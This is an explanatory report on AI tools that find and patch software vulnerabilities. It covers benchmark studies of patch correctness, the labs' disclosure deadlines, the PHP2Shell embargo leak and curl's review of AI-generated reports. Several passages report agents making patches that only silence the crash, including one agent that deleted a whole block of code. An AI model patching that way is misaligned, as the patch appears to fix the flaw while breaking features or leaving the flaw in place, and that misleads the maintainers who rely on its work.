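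CodeMender can also use SMT solvers, programs that determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. A solver could find a width and height, such as 65,537 and 65,536, that pass the height check but need more memory than the library allocates. For the size check, it could prove that no such pair exists. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of test runs, but it covers only the property that someone thought to write down, and solvers can perform poorly on large pieces of code. Popa and Flynn do not say how often CodeMender uses a solver.

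A separate tool based on a language model, called a critic, highlights the differences between the original and modified code and looks for regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. In one of Google's examples, the critic checks whether a rewritten function still behaves like the old one, and the agent revises its work if the critic finds a difference. The critic can catch changes that no test covers. But a critic built on a similar model may well make the same mistakes about the code as the agent, so it is a poor substitute for running the program.

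In another of Google's examples, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, but the mistake was in how the parser kept track of nested XML elements. The final patch changed only a few lines. Before OSS-Fuzz delivers a patch, it compiles the patched project in an isolated environment, reruns the crashing input and runs the project's functional tests. Both patches to the invented library would pass these checks, so the quality of a patch depends heavily on the earlier analysis and, for now, on Google's human reviewers. Popa and Flynn reported that Google had got 72 fixes into open source projects in six months, but did not say how many patches its reviewers had rejected.

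CodeMender can also change code that has no known bugs. Google used it to add `-fbounds-safety` annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library. An annotation tells the compiler how many elements a pointer may reach, and the compiler inserts a check before the program uses that pointer. If an index is out of range, the program stops before it can overwrite other memory. Attackers had used a buffer overflow in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, to break into iPhones without the owner tapping anything. Popa and Flynn say that the annotations would have made that flaw, and most other buffer overflows in the annotated code, unexploitable "forever". That is fair if exploiting a flaw means running the attacker's code, but an attacker could still make the program stop, which matters for software such as a server.

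### How often a tested patch is still wrong

A few years ago, AI patches mostly failed even the simple tests. Meta recounts that an early Google system fixed 15% of the fuzzing crashes in Google's own collection. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then organised the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help to find and repair 63 vulnerabilities in C and Java projects. The organisers had written most of the vulnerabilities for the contest so that no model could have seen the fixes. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. A correct patch earned up to six points, whereas an input that proved a bug existed earned at most two.

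Zhang and colleagues, several of whom were on the winning team, Team Atlanta, later gave the same vulnerabilities to two general patching tools. Experts read every patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, produced 53 such patches, of which 20 were wrong. A minimal patching agent did worse, with 26 wrong out of 57. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges.

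The two highest-scoring teams in the contest had error rates of 16% and 21%. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the program again after patching it, or have a model criticise the patch.

Newer models have improved on this, but less than one might hope. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model from February 2026 on the same 63 vulnerabilities, and researchers reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 vulnerabilities. Roughly 20% of their patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination.

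Of the 145 such patches, 55 changed or broke something the program was supposed to do, which was the most common fault. Another 38 treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer when the real mistake was in calculating how much to write. Some patches used a poor defence. For a variant of the Log4j vulnerability, many agents allowed certain protocols for remote lookups when the right fix was to disable the lookups.

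To make the task harder, Shen and colleagues chose 213 bugs in C and C++ projects whose proper fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. They also moved the bugs into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code, because about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' published ones. Each patch had to withstand further crashing inputs, pass the project's unit tests and give the same output as a correct patch on harmless inputs.

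Averaged over 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks. The best agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. It stopped the crash with 97.2% of its patches and solved 59.2% of the tasks. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per task increased the share solved to only 61.5%, so a lack of budget explains few of its failures. About half of the Codex patches that stopped the crash but failed the stricter tests only added a check near the crash. In nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, another agent deleted the entire block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

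Results are better on a more ordinary selection of bugs. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) evaluated patches for 112 past bugs from 84 projects, using the tests that the projects' developers had added with their own fixes. Patches by Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases and passed these tests in 60.7%, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the tests. The projects' older tests caught few bad patches, since 94.6% of the patches passed them.

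A patch can fail a developer's test and still fix the vulnerability. PHP's `range()` function, for example, used to crash when given a number and an empty array. A patch that rejects every mixture of types fixes that vulnerability, but it also breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept. A maintainer would have good reason to reject the patch because it would stop some users' programs from working.

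Le and colleagues also found that giving an older Claude model a readable reproducer for Go projects raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 69.4% to 95.2%. The share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. The reproducer is still worth supplying, but because of this gap a lab should keep some of its tests hidden from the agent and use them only on the finished patch.

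The most pessimistic figures come from *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complex vulnerabilities, varying the instructions and the quality of the information. According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (2026), only 26.0% of attempts fully fixed the flaw without materially changing the program's behaviour, and on average 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

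Trail of Bits, which has an interest in defending its own patching programme, objected that some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to test. By its count, 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the supplied exploit. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have held the tools back. The objection is a good reason not to apply the 26% figure to a well-run programme. But the 86% figure is no better as an estimate of correct patches, because blocking the supplied exploit is the same weak test that overstated the agents' performance in PatchBench. The researchers also generated all 6,480 patches for the same six vulnerabilities.

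These studies tested unreviewed patches from the agents. Patches that an engineer has reviewed, as in Patch the Planet, should be better, but none of the studies measured by how much. Review also takes a lot of work. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that for a complex flaw, a reviewer often has to learn enough to have written the patch. If the lab's reviewer skips that work, the maintainer will have to do it.

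Some warning signs are easy to check for. On the older benchmark, Shen and colleagues looked at 92 bugs that developers had fixed outside the functions in the crash report. Codex still changed a function from the crash report in 64% of its patches. A reviewer who sees a change only at the point of the crash should therefore ask how the bad value got there, and be equally suspicious of deleted features and new size limits.

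A lab can also generate several patches and compare them. Presumably, a patch that fixes only a symptom is easier to recognise beside one that removes the cause. Team Atlanta used different agents to generate patches, then had a model choose among those that passed the automatic checks. The selected patches were almost always better overall than those of the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough. *PatchIsland* (2026), which also combines several agents, repaired more vulnerabilities than two of the finalists' systems on a dataset from the competition.

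Sometimes the lab should let a project's maintainers write the patch. Trail of Bits privately reported several flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

### Tests, harnesses and build checks

Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions are arguably not bug fixes. At python.org, its engineers added an automatic check based on zizmor, the firm's tool for finding security mistakes in GitHub Actions, the scripts that many projects use to build and release software, and fixed everything it flagged. An attacker who controls those scripts may be able to tamper with a release without touching the source code, so this work protects against an attack that a patch to the source could not prevent. For RustCrypto, a collection of cryptography libraries, they corrected errors in the large-number arithmetic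 that other cryptographic code relies on, and proposed some new features.

Other contributions make later bugs easier to find. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes the model's work on zlib, a compression library that experts have examined for decades. The model built versions of zlib with different sanitizers and settings, took starting inputs from the existing tests, and wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points. Harnesses are small programs that feed generated data to a library. One of them simulated an operating system that could not accept data as fast as zlib produced it, and so reached states that earlier testing had missed. Trail of Bits estimates that an expert would have needed two or three weeks to do the same work.

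The engineers also compared the results of several cryptography libraries. Libraries that implement the same standard should give the same results, so a difference suggests that at least one is wrong. The comparison revealed a problem in PyCA's implementation of AES-GCM, a common encryption method, and several in the handling of certificates. The firm plans to add the certificate cases to x509-limbo, a shared collection of tests, where they can help libraries outside the programme.

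Kilian and Ingram list the upkeep of fuzzing harnesses among the burdens on maintainers, and a harness that nobody updates will stop compiling when the library's interface changes. A small test that fails without the fix and passes with it takes much less work to maintain. It also makes the project's test suite stricter for later patches.

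## Reporting the flaw and choosing when to publish

A lab with a tested patch can't simply publish it, because the patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. In the invented image library, anyone comparing the old and new code would notice the size check added to `image_alloc` and know what to attack in every copy that still lacked it. But while the lab and the maintainers keep the flaw secret, users stay exposed to anyone who has already found it, and they don't know to switch off the affected feature.

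The deadline in coordinated disclosure is a compromise between these two risks. Its length should depend on how long the maintainers need to fix the flaw and how soon somebody else will find it. AI may shorten both times, so the customary 90 days is no longer an obvious choice, and the labs disagree about what should replace it.

### The labs' written rules

For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical or high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 for all others. OpenAI sets no deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it reports privately and usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, though the policy lists many exceptions.

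Google's best-known disclosure rules come from Project Zero, its team of vulnerability researchers, which helped build Big Sleep. The team gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they fix it in time, waits another 30 days before publishing the details. OSS-Fuzz has also long used a 90-day limit.

| | Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI, policy of September 2025 | Google's Project Zero, rules as of 2025 |
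|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | None | 90 days |
| Extension | 14 days on request, if a fix is progressing | Not applicable | 14 days, if a fix is due within them |
| Flaws already under attack | 7 days, possibly 7 more | May publish at any time | 7 days, possibly 3 more |
| Silent maintainers | Outside coordinator after 15 days, publication at the deadline | May publish or tell a third party, with no set date | Publication at the deadline |
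| Delay before full technical details | Usually 30 days after a patch | None stated | 30 days after a patch that met the deadline |
| Who settles severity | Usually the maintainers | No rule; OpenAI may publish if the two sides disagree | Does not affect the deadline |
| Patch with the report | Yes, if Anthropic's tools produce one | Not promised | Not promised, though OSS-Fuzz now sends CodeMender's patches for some bugs |

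Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 4 January 2027. The deadline is 3 February, or 17 February if the maintainers are making progress and ask for more time. If they release a patch on 20 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw then but will normally hold back the full technical details until 19 February to give users time to update. If they release nothing, Anthropic publishes at the deadline while every user is still vulnerable. Technical detail could do the most harm in that case, but the policy doesn't specify how much Anthropic would give.

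Even when maintainers release a fix quickly, 30 days may not be long enough for it to reach everyone downstream. wolfSSL released its fix for the certificate flaw on 8 April 2026, so a 30-day wait would have ended on 8 May, eight weeks before Debian's backport for trixie. Anthropic can extend the wait when a patch is unusually hard to deploy or affects an unusually large number of users, but a slow update in one distribution might not qualify.

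Anthropic explains its policy only briefly, saying that AI tools find vulnerabilities faster and more cheaply, which creates problems of pace and scale. Presumably it also expects other people's models to find the same flaws. But a shorter deadline does not give a project more reviewers. Two volunteers who can together fix three vulnerabilities a week will fix about thirteen in 30 days, so Anthropic's promise to agree a pace with maintainers matters much more under the new deadlines than under the old one.

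Severity also matters more because it now determines the deadline. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainers' rating unless it has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. A maintainer who lowers a rating from high to medium therefore gains 15 days. This gives overworked projects a reason to understate severity, but it seems better than letting the finder decide, since Anthropic warns that its models can inflate severity.

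OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company set no deadline because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which might take longer and need closer collaboration to fix properly. This is generous to maintainers but makes it hard to predict when OpenAI will publish. The company may do so if it thinks a maintainer has not acted with "appropriate diligence", and a volunteer who has had a report for four months cannot know whether he has met that standard. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy.

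The policy is older than Patch the Planet and commits OpenAI to less. In it, OpenAI promises that a security engineer will review every report, and says that reports typically include the affected versions and, where possible, steps to reproduce the flaw. Projects outside the programme are not assured of the help with patches and tests that participants get.

The companies also differ on how much they reveal about a flaw before it is fixed. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found high-severity flaws in a popular mobile operating system, a widely used database and an operating system kernel. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not name the products because the fixes were still in progress. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes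 the name of the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Downstream companies can then prepare for an update, but attackers also learn which product to search.

### The argument over embargoes

A notice like that was fairly safe when searching a large codebase took an expert months. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who argues that AI agents can now turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit. Open source projects produce many such clues because their code changes, tests and discussions are mostly public. Madhavapeddy concludes that projects need to patch and release faster because attacks now follow disclosure sooner.

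Other people may also find the flaw independently. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wondered on the public mailing list oss-security whether to stop using embargoes for anything found with a language model. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, replied that his team was seeing independent groups report the same AI-found issue while it was still under embargo.

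Duplicate reports probably understate the problem, since an attacker who finds a flaw doesn't report it. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) argued in that thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that maintainers should assume any flaw found with a publicly available model is already public, and should fix it in the open if secrecy would slow them down. His argument is weaker for flaws found with an unreleased model, such as Mythos Preview in April 2026, but only until someone sells a comparable model.

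Embargoes also make it harder to fix flaws. Stanley (2026) writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that his projects were handling so many private reports that they were breaking embargoes by accident, sometimes before distributors had enough warning. To keep up, developers were pasting embargoed details into public AI services, and many resisted when told to stop. If the projects made reports public on arrival, the wider community could help fix the flaws.

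Stanley's colleagues gave him three reasons to keep embargoes. Some AI companies promise in their business contracts that models will not learn from customers' prompts. New data takes around six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the 90-day maximum embargo on his projects. Searching with these models is also slow and expensive, and "someone else could find it" is true of any flaw, given enough time and money. The first two reasons address only the fear that a model will leak the secret. The third bears directly on whether someone else will find the flaw, but searching is getting cheaper.

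A better argument for secrecy is that even if one attacker has found a flaw, publishing it tells all the others. Suppose maintainers need 60 days to fix a flaw in private but only 20 in public, where more people can help. In public, every attacker knows about the flaw for 20 days. In private, an average fraction *q* of attackers know about it over the 60 days. Counting only exposure before the fix, the embargo is better if 60*q* < 20, that is, if on average fewer than a third of attackers have found the flaw themselves. This crude model ignores users who would act on an early warning, and it treats all attackers as equally dangerous when the first to find a flaw may be the most capable. Still, a few duplicate reports don't show that an embargo is useless.

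Haste can also produce a bad patch. One participant in the thread suggested that anyone who publishes a flaw should at least include an AI-written fix. Brian May (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that simple patches that look good can hide serious security problems, and gave Debian's OpenSSL package as an example. In 2006, a Debian developer removed code that a memory-checking tool had flagged, which made the package's encryption keys easy to guess. Nobody noticed for almost two years, although the developer had asked about the change on a public OpenSSL mailing list.

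The Linux kernel has long kept its embargoes short. Its security documentation allows a finished fix for a secret flaw to be held for up to seven days while others prepare, or fourteen in exceptional cases. Alan Coopersmith, another participant in the thread, listed the developers of the kernel and of three programs that run the internet's domain name system among those who seemed to share Stanley's doubts. Stanley still accepted embargoes when necessary, but he would keep telling colleagues to avoid them otherwise and to be careful about which AI services they used during one.

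This is a reasonable rule for most bugs. If a flaw needs an unusual configuration or can only crash a program, an embargo probably does more harm than good. The case for secrecy is much stronger when a flaw lets strangers take over millions of servers and distributors need time to prepare.

### The PHP vulnerabilities of autumn 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, cites an estimate that more than 70% of websites use it. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers fixed two vulnerabilities, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. One was in how PHP handled running out of memory, and the other involved data left over from an earlier request.

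A PHP developer had already noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing something an outside audit had found, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, says the security team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, creating a new way to overload servers, or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus but could not agree, and it knew of no practical attack, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

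The Foundation later got PHP into Patch the Planet, and Calif, a security firm that works with OpenAI on the programme, began an audit on 30 July 2026. Soon afterwards Calif emailed Volker Dusch, the Foundation's AI security engineer, to ask for an urgent meeting (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Calif had a working exploit. It reported the flaw on 11 August, and the flaw turned out to have the same cause as the problem from 2024.

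According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, Calif had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used only generally available models, with no special tooling. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find flaws of this importance before criminals do. But Calif thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts.

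On the same day as Calif, OpenAI separately reported the same cause. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. Chainguard, a company that distributes secure builds of open source software, also found the problem on 16 October. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that the company's own tooling and a frontier model needed only a basic prompt and one night (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*).

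These discoveries are good evidence that flaws get rediscovered, but they were not entirely independent. OpenAI was paying for Calif's audit. Wiz used its own tool together with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Calif had also used. This fits Bachmeyer's warning that people with the same model will find the same flaw. Chainguard began its search after one of the original researchers told it that something was coming in PHP, and that very small clue was apparently enough.

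#### Seventy-one days to a fix

The labs and security firms supplied the reports, but PHP's developers had to make the fix. Both flaws were in code that almost every request uses, and the developers still faced the trade-offs that had stopped them in 2024. From 11 August the fix was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. OpenAI sent more ways to attack the flaw on 18 September, more than five weeks into the work. The Foundation's developers used AI to validate reports and to group those with the same cause, but a person worked on every patch.

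The fix came out 71 days after Calif's report, within a 90-day deadline. Under Anthropic's rules for 2027, the 30-day deadline would have passed on 10 September and the 14-day extension on 24 September, almost four weeks before PHP users had a fix. Anthropic reserves the right to move a deadline for "exceptional remediation complexity" and would very likely have done so here, but the maintainers would have depended on Anthropic's goodwill. They had already gone about two years without a deadline or a fix, though. A deadline in 2024 might have forced them to choose, but perhaps not wisely, since nobody had yet shown how serious the problem was.

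The embargo gave Linux distributions, hosting companies and other suppliers time to package the fix. Barnes reports that close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo, and many were preparing packages before the announcement. The PHP team's *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* (2026) gave administrators advance notice of the release so that they could be ready. The advisory that followed listed settings that would reduce the risk for people who couldn't update at once, with a warning that these did not make a server safe. The team also wrote minimal backports for three versions it no longer supports.

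#### How the secret got out

The plan held until around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the intended release, when the CVE numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* attributes the leak to a forum user who hadn't known about the restrictions. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after Calif deleted the original. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the Foundation thought the video had sped up other people's attempts to write an exploit. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, but could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

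Chainguard published fixed builds at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the planned release at 14:00. Anyone could then compare those builds with the old ones and study the fix, while most PHP users had nothing to install.

Lorenc defended the decision, saying that the flaw had been easy to find, that much was already public, and that other vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed that attackers were using exploits. Nils Adermann, a board member of the Foundation, replied that those vendors had reported only probing and attempts. He also said that Chainguard had not communicated with the PHP team, whereas Lorenc says he told the group straight away. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing, so no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it.

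InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, about three days before the CVE numbers leaked. Either details of the flaws had already leaked, or someone else had found a flaw, or a member of the group was testing it on systems that Amazon could observe. This doesn't contradict Adermann, because an attempt is not a successful attack, but it makes the embargo look less secure than its organisers had assumed.

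In its advance notice, the PHP team had reserved the right to release early if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. It was sensible for the project to keep that decision, but the group needed to agree on what would count as evidence. Before a lab or project gives a patch to a hundred companies, it should write down who can end the embargo, on what evidence, and how to reach that person at any hour.

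#### After the release

Many sites went offline before the patch was ready, partly because CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems down. Neither the patch nor a 30-day delay in publishing technical details does much for servers that nobody will update. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions that no longer get regular updates (cited in Greig). By 4 November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) was reporting widespread attacks on servers.

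The October patches were also incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that a related flaw, CVE-2026-115560, became public two days after their release. The PHP team thought the flaw needed such an unusual setup that a fix could wait for the next regular release, and pointed users to a protective setting it had already recommended. On 19 November PHP fixed seven critical vulnerabilities, including one that Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, attributes to an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

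Attackers therefore had four weeks to study the October changes and look for gaps in them. The best time to find such gaps is during the embargo, when only the defenders can see the patch. A lab that reports a flaw this serious could use some of its computing power to attack the proposed fix, which would help the maintainers more than another report of the original flaw.

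## How maintainers review what the labs send

Whether a report arrives under embargo or in public, someone on the project has to decide if it is correct and if the attached patch is safe to merge. Few projects have described this work in as much detail as curl, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly blogs about it.

In 2025 and early 2026, curl received so many worthless AI-written reports that it stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026. According to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the worthless reports were then replaced by a larger number of good ones. By autumn, hundreds had arrived within a few months, all of them involving AI. In November, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities so far that year, compared with the 188 that curl had published in its entire history up to May.

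### Two scans of curl

In spring 2026 the Linux Foundation offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview. He never received it, so someone who had access scanned curl's 178,000 lines for him and sent a report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reports that curl's security team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not list as vulnerabilities, and these were well explained, with hardly any false alarms.

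Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, though he acknowledged that they had easier bugs to find. Others quoted in SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* thought the result mostly showed how secure curl was. That can't be the whole explanation, because curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) attributes their discovery to a community effort after the Mythos result. The scan evidently missed quite a lot, but a single scan run by one person is a weak test of a model.

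The first email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, on 5 November, was nine times as long a list.

| Curl's verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total claimed as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

Each finding had its own report and reproducer, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg used scripts and "lots of manual fiddling" to file the findings as separate issues in curl's public tracker. He spread the filing over several days to soften the impact on the team, which then worked through all 45.

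Anthropic had rated one finding medium and the other 44 low. The curl team confirmed five of the 45 (11.1%) as vulnerabilities, including the medium one, which it downgraded to low. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem in the code. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of that difference is because curl has been gradually raising its bar for low severity.

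These results look much worse than those from Anthropic's own trial of the scanner, but that trial left out less severe findings. In a project as heavily tested as curl, most of the remaining flaws are minor, and minor flaws are the hardest to classify as either bugs or vulnerabilities.

Classifying a bug as a vulnerability creates much more work for curl's maintainers, who have to assign a CVE identifier, find out which versions have the flaw, and write an advisory. Everyone downstream then has to decide whether to act. Stenberg has considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the CVE programme has an appeals process, so someone else could issue the record instead. He does intend to reject more reports in which a model has combined curl's options in a sequence that no real application would use.

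The one completely wrong finding recommended replacing curl's correct method with an inferior one. A maintainer who merged that change would have introduced the vulnerability that the report described.

Some of the other patches were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and then write the fix. When Stenberg published his account, 11 of the reported problems were still unfixed, and nobody had yet analysed another 23 items that Anthropic had sent as ordinary bugs.

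Stenberg doesn't say how many hours the batch took. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open source cloud software, estimates that evaluating a report can take from hours to days. At only two hours each, 45 reports would take 90 hours, or 18 hours per confirmed vulnerability, not counting any fixes. The work was still useful because curl also learned of 36 bugs, but no user had ever complained of problems like these. Stenberg thinks it would be reasonable to reconsider curl's participation if the findings stay this trivial.

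On 15 September, before Anthropic launched the service, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a much more serious flaw, CVE-2026-92392, and reported it to curl. If curl was uploading data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, the server could interrupt the transfer in a way that left curl with a pointer to memory it had already freed. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, under rare conditions, run code on the victim's machine. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. It rated the flaw high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. Stenberg called the report and the reproducer "awesome".

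That report reached curl before the project enrolled in OSS Scanner, so curl could presumably leave the scanner and still hear about similar flaws. A less drastic option is to add its stricter definition of a low-severity flaw to its guidance for the scanner.

### Reviewing minor flaws in public

Curl's maintainers had already tried a break, accepting no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, although paying customers kept their support. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing queued contributions and working on neglected parts of the code. When Stenberg wrote about the break, he saw virtually no downside for the people involved but could not know whether attackers had gained from it.

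The flood of reports resumed, and since 26 October curl has required reporters to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public issues. It handles only high and critical ones in private. A maintainer labels each new issue as awaiting assessment, and anyone can comment on whether it is a vulnerability and how severe it is. Outsiders can also propose a fix, review someone else's, or dispute the assessment.

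Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. He also wants better scrutiny of fixes. Whenever curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, researchers immediately run their models on the fixes to look for omissions and similar mistakes nearby. If they can see a fix before the release, they can find these problems in time to correct them, which would have helped PHP in October.

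Attackers can read the issues too, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw. He thinks reporters are unlikely to post a severe flaw in public by mistake, because they almost never understate a problem. The greater risk may be that curl's team wrongly dismisses a vulnerability as an ordinary bug, leaving the report public with no urgency about fixing it.

The Linux kernel's rules, drafted in May 2026 by Willy Tarreau, who works with the kernel's security team, reduce this risk a little. In *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as already public, since several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. But he asks them to withhold the reproducer until a maintainer requests it, which gives an attacker less to start from, though it also makes it harder for volunteers to help.

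### What a reviewer has to work out

A patch saves the maintainer some typing, and a good one shows where the finder thinks the problem is. But the maintainer still has to understand what caused the bug, what else depends on the changed code, and whether anyone relies on the old behaviour.

One of curl's fixes from June was tiny but involved all of this. Some websites use a wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain. Curl should not accept a wildcard for a numerical address such as 192.168.0.1. But its function for recognising numerical addresses returned false if the address ended with an extra dot, so curl treated "192.168.0.1." as a name and accepted wildcards for it.

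A patch could make curl reject such addresses, correct that one check, or remove the dot. All three would pass a test for the wildcard problem. Stenberg chose to remove the dot when curl first reads the address, so the rest of the program never has to handle it. Browsers seem to do the same, but at least one user complained because they had expected curl to return an error. Choosing among the three takes knowledge of how people use curl, most of which is not in the code.

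A reviewer can't always decide alone how to apply a security fix. Under Python's *Security policy*, the language's Steering Council and release managers decide whether a fix may break existing programs in a stable version. They may also leave the fix out of some versions or turn it off by default.

#### Debian's OpenSSL change

Debian's mistake of 2006, which Brian May cited in the argument over embargoes, shows how badly a reasonable-looking patch can turn out. OpenSSL made encryption keys from a pool of random data. Two of its functions contained the same line, which mixed a buffer's contents into the pool. In one function, the buffer could contain leftover memory, which triggered warnings from a memory-checking tool. In the other, the buffer held the random data itself. A Debian developer removed the line from both functions.

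After that, only the process ID still varied, a number the operating system assigns to each running program. At the time, Linux allowed at most 32,768 process IDs, so an attacker could generate in advance every possible key of a given type and size for a given kind of processor. The warnings had stopped, and the keys still encrypted and decrypted correctly, so ordinary tests would have passed.

The developer had asked about the change on an OpenSSL mailing list, but nobody there noticed the side effect, as Mark Cox of Red Hat pointed out when the flaw became public (Cox, 2008, *The Debian/Ubuntu SSL bug*). Stoica (2008), in *DEBIAN*, blamed both the Debian maintainer for the patch and OpenSSL's developers for not warning him. Linux Magazine's *The Debian OpenSSL disaster* recommends commenting code and asking questions with as much context as possible. Either might have been enough to prevent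 the flaw. A comment beside the second line could have recorded that all the randomness entered there, and a question that showed both functions would have made the difference easier to see.

An AI agent that has to clear a sanitizer error is in much the same position as that developer. A reviewer of its patch should check what each deleted line did, even if the sanitizer no longer reports an error.

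#### The University of Minnesota's patches

In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux maintainers a few patches under false names. The patches appeared to fix small bugs, but most would have introduced a vulnerability, because the researchers wanted to see whether reviewers would notice. The experiment caused an uproar in April 2021. Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university, and kernel developers re-examined its earlier work.

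The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported the next month that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch from the experiment. More worryingly, developers re-examined 435 of the university's other patches, which were apparently honest, and found that reviewers had missed mistakes in about 15% of them. Of the faulty patches, 39 still needed fixing, and later changes had already corrected the other 25.

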